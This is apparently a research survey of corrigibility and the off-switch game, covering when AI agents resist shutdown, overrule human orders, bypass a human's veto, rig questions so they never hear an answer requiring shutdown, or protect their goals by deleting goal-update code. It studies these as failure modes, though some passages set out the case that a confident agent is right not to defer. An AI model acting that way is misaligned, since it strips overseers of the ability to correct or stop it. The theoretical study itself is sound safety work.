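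The option value of staying on, which earlier gave the agent a reason not to shut itself down, here gives it a reason to disobey. The agent should still comply if resisting would do more than 1.24 of harm, or if people would achieve more than 1.24 with it off.

For an agent to remain correctable, its reason to accept correction must survive learning. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes MIRI's original idea as an agent that "somehow understands that it may be flawed". Designers have to guarantee in advance that this understanding survives while the agent learns about the world and repairs its own thinking. Gillen notes that a toy prior that never updates certain beliefs is easy to write, but building one into a realistic general reasoner is much harder, because the reasoner has to grow confident about nearly everything else. His example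 is a mind that consults an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. As the mind learns, it consults the overseer less, and eventually not at all.

### When the rule for learning is wrong

An agent's refusal to defer may do people little harm if it has learned what they really want, but it is damaging when the agent has learned something else. The agent's conclusions from human behaviour depend on its prior and on the rule it uses to turn that behaviour into evidence about its target, and people have to supply both.

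Astral Codex Ten's version is an AI whose target is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain which colour that is, and it learns from humans' reactions. When they scream at the blue paperclips, it concludes that blue was the wrong colour, and it ends up certain that they like red. The humans are horrified by the paperclips themselves, but none of the AI's hypotheses allows for people who don't want any. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses that the prior includes, so further evidence makes the AI more confident without correcting this error.

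A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, distinguishes learning the facts about people from specifying the procedure that picks out the human utility function from those facts. Learning the facts is comparatively easy, and even a permanently misaligned agent would do it, if only to deceive people. Specifying the procedure is the hard task. Unlike Bayes' rule, the procedure is not universal, and an alien species would need a different one to find its own values. An agent would resist changes to this procedure, just as an agent with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal.

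*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to optimise a human's utility function, and that nobody knows how to build one reliably. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to question whether such a function exists. If some human values are incommensurable, there is no true utility function to find. An agent whose hypotheses are all utility functions can be unsure which one a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that she has none.

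### Would the agent be wrong to refuse?

Russell objects that the paperclip story depends on an absurd prior. The AI can end up certain of a very bad utility function only if its prior gives probability zero to everything except three colours of paperclip. With a sensible prior, it would stay cautious, ask permission and keep observing.

Defenders of assistance games take this further. Suppose the truth is among the agent's hypotheses and its beliefs are sound. If it refuses shutdown because it expects to serve people's real preferences better than they would by themselves, that expectation is probably right, and switching it off would leave them worse off by their own standards. The remaining danger is that its beliefs are unsound. This could result from a bug, though bugs threaten every approach to alignment, or from competition, if developers select systems for effective action and neglect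 accurate belief. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference comes down to the effort needed to keep an agent well calibrated and to misspecification, an error in its prior or model that leaves the truth out or gives it far too little weight.

This seems logically correct, but accepting it means accepting most of what the critics wanted to establish. They value an off switch chiefly as protection in case the designers got the prior wrong. If the incentive to defer lasts only when the prior is right, it does not last in the cases where people most need that protection.

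Russell also argues that the prior needn't be perfect. If it leaves out the true utility function but includes one that delivers 99.9 per cent of the benefit, he thinks people would probably still do far better than they would on their own. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people can currently state would converge on values far from human ones, and that maximising those values would destroy everything people care about. Neither offers a proof, and the off-switch game doesn't model the point they disagree about, which is how small errors in a learning rule grow when a powerful system optimises the outcome.

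In a further reply, Russell treats "do nothing, keep observing" as one more action in the game, which the AI should announce and then wait for a verdict on, unless it already knows what the verdict will be. He sees no problem if the observing is guaranteed to be harmless. This works for a human who never errs, because her move towards the switch would reduce to zero the probability that the goal is right, and the AI would gain nothing by resisting her. But in the example above she was right only 80 per cent of the time, and the agent gained 1.24 by ignoring a verdict she had already given.

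### Can new evidence always reopen the question?

In the comments on his post, Gillen granted that an agent which updates when people correct it is behaving corrigibly. But he said the mechanism isn't corrigible, because it stops working after some number of updates, and corrigibility was supposed to persist despite the designers' mistakes. A commenter replied that a Bayesian agent can always be corrected. Its probabilities have the martingale property, meaning that its expected probability after the next observation equals its current one. However confident it has become, enough contrary evidence will lower its confidence again. The commenter added that about 30 bits of evidence, roughly a one-in-a-billion surprise, should prompt a good reasoner to look for hypotheses it had missed.

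The martingale property guarantees only that the agent's expected credence after an update equals its current credence. The commenter wrongly took it to mean that the credence is as likely to fall as to rise. In the worked example, the agent's credence is 0.8, and it expects this to rise to 0.9 with probability 0.8 and fall to 0.4 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.8, but a rise is four times as likely as a fall. The agent also calculates this average using its own probabilities, so if the designers gave it a wrong prior, its expectations about future evidence are wrong too.

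Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero, so an agent that invents new hypotheses when surprised is following some further procedure, which designers also have to get right. That procedure helps only if the agent is surprised. An AI that expected people to scream at paperclips of the wrong colour, for example, learns nothing new when they do.

The commenter accepted that a capable reasoner would eventually treat people as little more than a source of data, and thought it unreasonable to ask for anything else. On this view, the agent would never stop deferring to people who correct it only for good reasons. The commenter and Gillen disagree partly about what "corrigible" means and partly about who judges whether a reason is good, which the commenter's proposal leaves to the agent.

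### Does a well-informed agent need to defer?

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which extends the game to players who each see only part of the situation, proves that a fully informed AI never needs to defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that good results and openness to correction don't imply each other. An agent can obey every correction and still do harm, or do good on average while ignoring its overseers. Someone who cares only about results may not mind an informed AI that doesn't defer, but people who can't yet tell whether an agent is aligned have a use for corrigibility that they wouldn't have if they knew it was.

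An agent that knows what people want may also not be fully informed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly might still lack some fact about the world, and so might choose an action that the human knows would be disastrous.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, identifies another reason to accept oversight that can remain after an agent has no doubt about its goal. He calls an agent "settled" when it expects no corrective value of any kind from human intervention. An agent can be certain of its objective and still not be settled, because it expects overseers to catch mistakes in how it carries the objective out. Suppose it is sure that a sound run is worth +10 but expects 10 per cent of its runs to contain a fault that makes them worth −20. If overseers stop half of the faulty runs and 2 per cent of the sound ones, oversight gains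 1.0 per run on average and loses 0.18. The agent should therefore keep the oversight, even with nothing left to learn about its goal.

This weakens the claim that deference must end when value learning does. But as an agent becomes more competent, it makes fewer mistakes for others to catch. In the example, if the fault rate falls below about 2 per cent and the overseers stay the same, oversight does more harm than good. Clark grants that researchers dispute how common settled agents are, and that nobody has tested the competence part of the definition.

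### Getting the rule right in time

Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side and traces the dispute to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell and Yudkowsky agree on more than their tone suggests. Russell argues that finding a rule for learning values is real progress, just as writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that a perfect rule would produce an agent that people could safely leave in charge. But he objects that such an agent still wouldn't let people edit the rule, so they would have to get it right before switching the agent on.

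Safety then depends on whether people can find and check such a rule while they can still overrule the system that uses it. One hope is that full updating is far off. Until then, the agent has a real incentive to defer, and research on human judgement might improve the rule quickly enough to keep each generation of systems safe. A more cautious suggestion is to apply the rule to human data and inspect the preferences it infers before giving it to a powerful agent. This would catch a rule that infers an obsession with paperclips, but it would be less useful against an error that appears only in situations nobody thought to examine.

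Gillen's post is mainly about errors of that kind. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix every leak they see and still know little about how the ship will do in the storm, unless they have a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. He argues that AI developers lack such a theory, and that training away a visible fault may hide its cause. He would want to read a Bayesian agent's prior and check that it is reasonable. He thinks the present path is almost certain to fail. But this rests on his own rough count of the ways a flawed design could pass every test, and he admits that looking for flaws may lead him to overestimate them.

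The commenter who had defended Bayesian agents replied that safety engineers always face this problem and handle it by extending their tests gradually, such as by taking the ship out to sea for half an hour on a calm day. The commenter guessed that the field was about a tenth of the way through that work and doubted that it would finish within five years.

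## Wrong priors, unreliable human signals and private information

An agent can stop deferring to people long before it has learned what they know. This can happen from the start if its reward function contains a mistake, if the human sometimes gives the wrong answer, or if the human can't see what the agent sees.

### A sign error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) uses a small decision tree to show how a programming mistake removes an AI system's incentive to accept shutdown. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the tree, the system has a safe option worth 1 to the human and a risky option worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows $\theta$, and the system can learn it from her orders.

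In 10 per cent of cases, the programmer gets a sign wrong, and the system values the risky option at $2+52\theta$. This is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the system takes the risky option whatever she orders.

| Reward function | $\theta$ | Probability | System's choice | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | risky | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | safe | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 0.05 | risky | 2 |
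| Faulty | 1 | 0.05 | risky | −50 |

The last row has a probability of 5 per cent, but it lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other rows add at most 1.45, so the human is better off not using the system.

Carey then adds a shutdown button, which she can press after the system has set off towards the risky payoff but before it does any harm. Shutdown is worth 0. The faulty system ignores the button because it values continuing at 2 or more for either value of $\theta$, so no posterior can bring the average below 0. Her order doesn't lower the system's estimate either. The system assumes that she gives the best order more than 99 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Shutdown is never best under its own reward function, so it treats her order as random.

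A little doubt about the sign would fix this. Suppose the system gives a 1 per cent chance to a sign error and expects 1 per cent of her orders to be random. A shutdown order then raises the probability that continuing has a value of −50 from 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. The expected value of continuing is now about −19, so the system shuts down.

But the designers would have to think of including that doubt, and do the same for every other mistake they might have made. Carey argues that a system built this way is corrigible only if it is uncertain about everything that could matter. No system can reason over all possible worlds and all possible values, so designers will use approximations, which can also contain bugs.

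Hard-wiring the system to obey shutdown orders helps at first. The human can order the safe option and then, if the system takes the risky path anyway, order it to shut down. This earns 1 when the reward function is correct and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if a second path to the risky reward avoids the point where the human can press the shutdown button, the faulty system takes that path and the loss of 50 occurs again. A reward of 100 for shutting down would stop the faulty system, but it would also stop the sound one, and the game would be worth nothing. Carey also tries rewarding the system for shutting down with exactly what it expected to get from continuing. This works if avoiding the button lowers the system's reward by 0.01, but fails if avoiding it raises the reward by 0.01.

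Carey chose the 10 per cent and the 50 to make a point, so the example isn't evidence of how often such faults occur. It does show that uncertainty about values isn't enough to make a system correctable, because the faulty system begins exactly as uncertain about $\theta$ as it should be.

### When obedience costs value

If agents can be this wrong, one response is to make them follow every order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out what that would cost. In their model, the human orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow the order. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as its speed and its price, and only the human knows the weights. If $o_n$ is her order at step $n$ and $a_n$ is what the robot does, the robot's autonomy advantage is

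$$\Delta_n=\mathbb{E}[R(a_n)-R(o_n)],$$

the extra reward it expects to produce compared with simply obeying.

An obedient robot has an advantage of zero by definition. A robot with a correct model can use the human's orders to estimate the weights and then take the action that looks best. This robot can't do worse than the obedient robot on average, because obeying is always one of its options. Milli and colleagues prove that it obeys every order if and only if the human never errs.

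In the simulations, the robot chooses among ten actions with ten features each. As it learns, it gains more by overruling the human and obeys her less often, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best. The worse her judgement, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling her, but the longer it takes to learn from her orders.

These results assume that the robot's model is correct. If the model leaves out a feature that the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should, and its advantage can become negative. For example, a delivery robot might know about speed and fuel but not about noise. If its owner orders it to take the long way round a hospital, nothing in its model explains the order, so it treats the order as a mistake and drives past the wards. Carey's faulty system makes the same error about the shutdown order.

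Extra features do much less damage. They give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it obeys more often than it would with the true model. It still reaches the maximum advantage eventually. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

They also compare two ways of estimating the weights. The optimal robot combines her orders with a prior, while a maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior and uses the weights that make her orders most probable. The maximum-likelihood robot is safer in two respects. It follows her first order whenever some possible weights would make that order best, which the optimal robot may not do. It also behaves the same way if the designers misjudge how error-prone she is, because the misjudgement multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. For the optimal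 robot, the same misjudgement changes how heavily her orders count against the prior, which can change what it does. Designers can't easily avoid misjudging her because, as Clark notes, nobody can infer both what people value and how rational they are from behaviour without adding normative assumptions.

Because the maximum-likelihood robot obeys first orders, it can also test its own model. During a trial period, it follows every order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were the only one it had received. A robot with the right features should nearly always find that it would have. If the robot often finds that it would have acted differently, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying permanently. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when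 none were.

Carey describes a fault that this test would miss. Suppose the robot's world model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot performs the bad one whenever it chooses that combined action. During the trial, the human keeps ordering the good action and the robot predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes. From then on it always performs the bad action, which means that if the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down again.

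### How small an error rate ends deference

In the cases so far, the robot's model was wrong. Neth keeps the model correct but lets the human's answer occasionally be wrong. He returns to the example of Rob booking a hotel for Alice. The booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right.

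Now let her answer be wrong with probability $e$. With probability 0.9 she wants the hotel, which is then worth 45 on average, and she approves it with probability $1-e$. With probability 0.1 she doesn't want it, which makes it worth −5 on average, and she approves it by mistake with probability $e$. Asking and doing as she says is worth

$$0.9(1-e)\times45-0.1e\times5=40.5-41e.$$

This falls below 40 once $e$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent, or one answer in 82. The threshold is low because Alice's veto saves Rob only 0.5 on average, while a wrong answer usually rejects a good booking. It falls further as Rob becomes more confident that the booking is good. If his range runs from −1 to 99, he stops deferring once about one answer in 9,800 is wrong. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if he is confident enough.

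Alice's answer could mislead Rob for many reasons. Rob might mishear her over a bad line, or she might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically. Designers could try to build a version of Rob that gives these possibilities no weight, but Neth doubts they would deploy it, because an assistant that ruled out the possibility that people misrepresent their wishes would do badly at many tasks.

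Rob still values information here, as Good's theorem implies, but deferring means he can't book after hearing a no. At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.68. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking without asking.

The two are equal because Rob would book whatever Alice said. After a no, there is an 84 per cent chance that she really doesn't want the hotel. But booking is still worth 2.76 on average, because she loses only about 5 if the no was genuine and gains about 45 if it was a mistake. So Rob is willing to listen, but he would book even when he thinks she probably meant no. Neth calls this kind of incentive to listen "cold comfort".

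### Agents that avoid information

Some agents would not want to hear the answer, because they don't meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Neth discusses such agents in general terms. The numerical examples below are constructed to show how this can happen in the recurring example, where running is worth +10 if the goal is right and −20 if it is wrong.

**Risk-weighted utility.** Lara Buchak's theory lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability and the agent is 90 per cent sure of its goal, running is worth $-20+30\times0.9^2=4.3$.

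The agent can check first for a warning, which has probability 1/6 if the goal is right and 1/2 if it is wrong. A warning would lower its confidence to 0.75. Running would then be worth −3.1, and the agent would stop. Viewed in advance, checking leads to −20 with probability 0.05, to 0 with probability 0.2 and to +10 with probability 0.75, so it is worth

$$-20+20\times0.95^2+10\times0.75^2=3.7.$$

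The agent prefers not to check because it foresees that a warning would make it stop, and that three in four warnings would be false alarms. An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs would run despite a warning, so the check would neither help nor harm it.

**Imprecise probabilities.** An agent might hold a range of probabilities where its evidence doesn't support a single number, and judge each option by the worst case in the range. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure of its goal, so that running is worth 4 and stopping is worth 0. An informant of unknown reliability offers to say whether the goal is right. Whichever answer the informant gives, the probability that the goal is right could then be anything from 0 to 1, because the informant might always be right or always be wrong. Running is now worth −20 in the worst case, so the agent stops. Merely hearing the answer would reduce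 the value of the agent's best option from 4 to 0, so the agent would give up some value to avoid hearing it.

**Doubt about its own updating.** An agent may also suspect that it will mishandle the evidence. In the original example, running at once is worth 4 and looking first is worth 5.6. If there is a chance $f$ that the agent will react backwards, running after a warning and stopping after silence, then looking is worth $5.6-7.2f$, and the agent should skip it once $f$ exceeds 22 per cent. After two silences, a single warning should no longer change the agent's decision, so looking has no benefit and any doubt is a reason to skip it. Neth thinks advanced agents will have such doubts. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that understands it is a physical system will know that its updating can malfunction.

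People could decline to build agents averse to risk or ambiguity, but Neth replies that many people have these attitudes themselves and might want an assistant to share them. He also grants that nothing in current architectures such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, obviously corresponds to any of these decision rules.

Aversion to information undermines deference only where the human's signal can mislead or the agent keeps the final decision. In the original game, the human never errs and her verdict takes effect automatically, so waiting yields $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. That is at least as good as acting or switching off for every possible value of $U$, so an agent that is cautious about risk or ambiguity would still wait. It also wouldn't need to trust its own updating, because it has nothing left to decide after choosing to wait.

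### Private information

The human in the off-switch game also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and keeps the others, including a perfectly rational human and a shared payoff. Its main example is about deleting files. An assistant writes a piece of code, which is equally likely to be legacy code, meant for version 1.0 of an operating system, or modern code, meant for version 2.0. The human knows which version she has, and each version is equally likely. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has written. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

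| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This gains the +3 from code she would have blocked for fear of a crash and raises the average to 1.75, the most they can achieve. The assistant bypasses her on legacy code even though she makes no mistakes and they want the same thing.

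The assistant could solve this by telling her which kind of code it has. She could then refuse both harmful combinations, and the average would rise to 2 with the assistant always asking. The paper proves that, in general, if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, some best joint strategy has it always defer. But if it can communicate only part of what it knows, it can end up deferring less than if it could communicate nothing.

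Giving the human more information can also make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she can see only the first digit, the best joint strategy is for the assistant to ask every time, which gives a payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, asking every time would give 7/6, but they can get 4/3 if the assistant runs one type of code without asking. When it does ask, she learns that the code is of the other type, and she knows her version well enough to use that information.

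More information can't lower the payoff if both players choose the best joint strategy. But a human who ignores what the assistant's request implies may do worse with better information, which could give the assistant an incentive to keep her less informed. The paper leaves open how often this happens in practice.

### Several agents under one switch

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether agents that would each defer on their own still defer in a group. The earlier *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) covers only simpler cases, such as two agents with identical beliefs.

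In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. She knows what each campaign would earn but makes mistakes, with an error parameter $\beta$ of 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget and earn $0.4u_1+0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1 in both cases.

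Alone, each agent would ask the manager. With these numbers the condition $\sigma^2>2\beta|\mu|$ requires an expected value between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.48 is just inside. With both agents present, the payoffs are as follows, agent 1's expectation first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

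If both agents ask, agent 1 can do better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Once both launch, neither gains by going back to asking. Switching off, which the table omits, is never better. Each agent launches because it expects the other's campaign to lose money, and asking would let the manager run only that campaign.

Agrawal and colleagues trace this to what an agent adds, given what the others do. When agent 2 launches, agent 1's campaign changes the total by $0.4u_1-0.4u_2$. Agent 1 expects this change to be worth 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. Under the same condition, agent 1 would ask only if the expected value were below 0.16, so it is far too confident to ask.

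If the payoffs add up, the other agent's contribution cancels out, and a group defers exactly when each member would defer alone. This result can fail if the payoffs are even slightly non-additive. When the error parameter and the variance are both 1, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action would defer, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together raises its expected payoff to 0.55, and it acts. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining payoffs, but leave those results to a longer version of the paper.

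The failure again depends on human error. A manager who never erred would always pick the best available combination, so asking could never make things worse, whatever the agents believed about each other. In this example, the two agents must also disagree sharply about the same two campaigns. Designers could try to give the agents shared beliefs, but some groups with shared beliefs also fail in the paper's plots.

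### The reply that the agent is right

One could answer that the agent ought to act as it does in most of these cases, because an agent that knows more than a person sometimes shouldn't defer to her. Rob has good reason to think that Alice's "no" might be a mistake, the assistant with the legacy code gets her a better result by not asking, and the robot in Milli and colleagues' simulations does better by overruling bad orders.

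Neth accepts that Rob is rational, and that his choice looks fine from outside if his prior is reasonable. The problem is how much depends on that prior. With his original range of −40 to 60, Rob would defer to Alice as long as she was wrong less than 31 per cent of the time. With a range of −10 to 90, the limit is 1.2 per cent. If Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time and says no, the first Rob obeys her and the second books the hotel, only because their designers gave them different priors.

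The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers the task of writing down a correct reward function. Neth thinks a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. A poor prior does little harm if the human never errs, but if her signals can mislead, it can stop the robot from waiting for her decision in the very cases where she needs to overrule it.

Neth also discusses an example from Russell in which the action, unlike a hotel booking, can't be undone. Rob plans to stop climate change by a method that turns the sky permanently orange. He is confident that people will accept this and slightly unsure whether he would understand their answer, so he goes ahead without asking. An agent that almost always defers could still do irreparable damage the one time it doesn't, and Neth sees no reason to expect such occasions to be rare, because misleading signals are common.

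*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* answers the same reply differently. The players' shared payoff may be only the closest fit to the human's behaviour, and a single payoff function may be unable to express everything she cares about. If so, the strategy that maximises the payoff can still be bad for her, and the assistant has less reason to bypass her than one would conclude from the payoffs alone.

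Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to obey in the long run, but to err towards obedience while their models are still unreliable. This is sensible advice for designers who know that their models are unreliable. It gives up some value to protect against mistakes they haven't found. But it doesn't guarantee deference, and Neth doubts that such a guarantee is available. Proving that an agent will always defer requires strong assumptions about how the agent reasons and how well it can read people, and real agents may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions would cover more agents, but those considered here are too weak to guarantee deference. Neth leaves open whether some intermediate set would be enough.

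## Agents whose goals change as their beliefs change

In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is always to do what the human wants, though its beliefs about what she wants can change. Designers can also build an agent whose goal changes as it learns. Such an agent might ask what to pursue, hear "A" and pursue A from then on. When it plans, it has to compare futures in which it will have different goals. Whether it welcomes new information, including information that would lead it to shut down, depends on which goal it uses to compare them.

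Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives an early design. He argued that an agent built to maximise rewards would pursue the rewards themselves, which differ from what people want. His "value learner" instead starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule, supplied by its designers, for what counts as evidence about which one is right. If $h$ is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

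$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The agent scores each future by the utility functions it would consider probable at the end of that future. This works well if $P(U\mid h)$ is an honest estimate of a fact the agent can't change. If the agent's actions can influence which utility function the rule picks out, the same formula rewards the agent for ending up with one that is easy to satisfy.

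### One question scored in three ways

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely to be right. Serving A yields 10 if A is right, serving B yields 3 if B is right, and serving the wrong goal yields 0. If the agent doesn't ask which is right, it does best to serve A, which yields 5 on average. It can also ask someone who will answer honestly, or rig the question so that the answer is always "A", for example by wording it in a leading way. Either way, it then adopts the goal given in the answer.

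| | Today's goal | The goal held afterwards | A fixed but unknown target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A without asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask honestly | 3.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Rig the answer to "A" | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The agent's current goal is an even mixture of A and B. Under that goal, serving A is worth 5 and serving B is worth 1.5. If the agent asks and the honest answer is "B", it will serve B, so asking is worth only 3.25 on average. An agent that scores the future by its current goal would give up as much as 1.75 in value to prevent the update.

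If the agent scores outcomes by the goal it will hold afterwards, an honest question is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times3=6.5$. A rigged question guarantees that the agent will hold and serve goal A, which scores 10, so the agent would give up as much as 3.5 to rig the question. But the rigged answer carries no information about which goal is right, so the true worth of the rigged question is still 5.

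An agent with a fixed but unknown target treats the answer as evidence about something it can't alter. Good's theorem applies to this agent, which would give up as much as 1.5 for an honest answer and nothing for a rigged one.

Now suppose that if B is right, running is worth −2 whatever the agent does, while being off is worth 0 under either goal. The agent should then shut down if it asks honestly and the answer is "B". Asking honestly is worth 5, and running without asking is worth 4. Rigging the answer to "A" scores 10 by the later goal but is truly worth 4. An agent that uses its later goal will therefore rig the question, so it will never get the answer that would have led it to shut down.

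If the agent can't rig the question, it will still ask while both answers are equally likely, because asking is worth 5 and running without asking is worth 4. But suppose it finds out that the honest answer will be "B", and its learning rule changes its goal only when it hears an answer. Asking would then lead to shutdown, which is worth 0. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its even mixture of goals, under which running is worth 4. So it avoids the question and runs, although the true value of running is −2. A fixed-target agent that foresees an honest "B" already believes B is right, so it shuts down without asking.

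### Why an agent may block its own learning

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how a designer can accidentally make an agent judge its later actions by today's goal. His agent gives even odds to two goals, baking cakes and killing people, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks which goal is right and then acts on the answer, its expected value is 2. But a common shortcut uses the probability that a goal is right given the agent's present evidence, instead of the probability that it is right in the world the agent ends up in. The agent then applies its present even odds even to actions it would take after hearing the answer. It calculates an expected value of 1 for asking and 1.5 for killing without asking, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this the naive "Cake or Death" problem and warns that, outside a toy model, the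 mistake is easy to make without realising it.

An agent can also be designed to judge future outcomes by its current goal, which gives it a reason to protect that goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can rewrite their own policy or utility function. Their "realistic" agent predicts how its modified self would act and judges the results by its current utility function. They prove that if this agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function in the situations it actually encounters.

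For example, a chess program might find a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. The realistic agent won't use it, because its later self would have no reason to win at chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain won't change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues extend this result to every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

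This stability is harmful if the original goal is wrong or unfinished. Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its goal. If the designers intended the agent to learn its values by changing its utility function over time, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. In the worked example, the agent would gain 1.75 by deleting the code that updates its goal.

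A "hedonistic" agent instead scores each moment by the goal it will hold at that moment. It wants to install a utility function that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether the agent would then fight to survive or be indifferent to shutdown. That presumably depends on the off value. If utility stops accruing at shutdown, the agent would lose all its future utility, but if the new function also assigns 1 to futures in which the agent is off, it would lose nothing. In either case, evidence about its original goal doesn't affect whether it resists shutdown.

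### Learning that the agent can steer

An agent that uses its later goal needs some other protection against choosing that goal for convenience. Armstrong proposes a rule that he calls "conservation of expected ethics". If $C(u)$ means that utility function $u$ is correct, then for every available action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[P(C(u)\mid a)]=P(C(u)).$$

The agent may expect to learn which goal is right, but the rule is that no action can change the average of the probabilities it expects to assign afterwards. In the worked example, asking honestly moves the probability of A from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 with equal chances, so the average stays at 0.5. Rigging the question breaks the rule because it moves the probability of A to 1 for certain.

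Armstrong then shows that the rule isn't strong enough. Suppose the agent can make either cakes or deaths, three of whichever is easier or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is easier but will find out before it acts. With even odds on the two goals, it plans to make three of the easier thing, for an expected utility of 1.5. If someone tells it that the right goal is the harder one, it will make only one of that thing, for a utility of 1. The probability that cake is right is still one half, so the answer satisfies the rule, yet the agent would rather not hear it. To prevent this, the rule has to hold given any fact, such as the fact that cakes are easier. Armstrong says he doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger version, and that it may be too strict to be useful.

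*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines these ideas precisely. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every complete history. A learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ to each reward function after a complete history $h$. The agent also has a prior $\xi$ over the environments $\mu$ it might be in.

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if some distribution $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every $R$ and $h$,

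$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines how likely each reward function is to be right and the agent can only find out which environment it is in. Otherwise, the process is influenceable.

For **unriggable** learning, let $e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)R$ be the average reward function after history $h$. The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the expected value

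$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow. Otherwise it is riggable. The question in the worked example is riggable because an honest policy leads to an even mixture of the two goals on average, and a rigging policy leads to A alone.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who treats the first answer as final.

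- If the parents are sure to agree and each career is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks her, banking becomes right for certain, and if the child asks him, medicine does. No fact about the environment can fix both results.
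- If the mother is known to favour banking and the father medicine, the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because whatever a Bayesian agent does, the probabilities it expects to hold after updating equal its current ones. The main theorem is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly on a larger set of environments, with the same probabilities for what the agent will observe and the same average reward function after every complete history. Every policy therefore has the same value under both processes, so the same policies are optimal.

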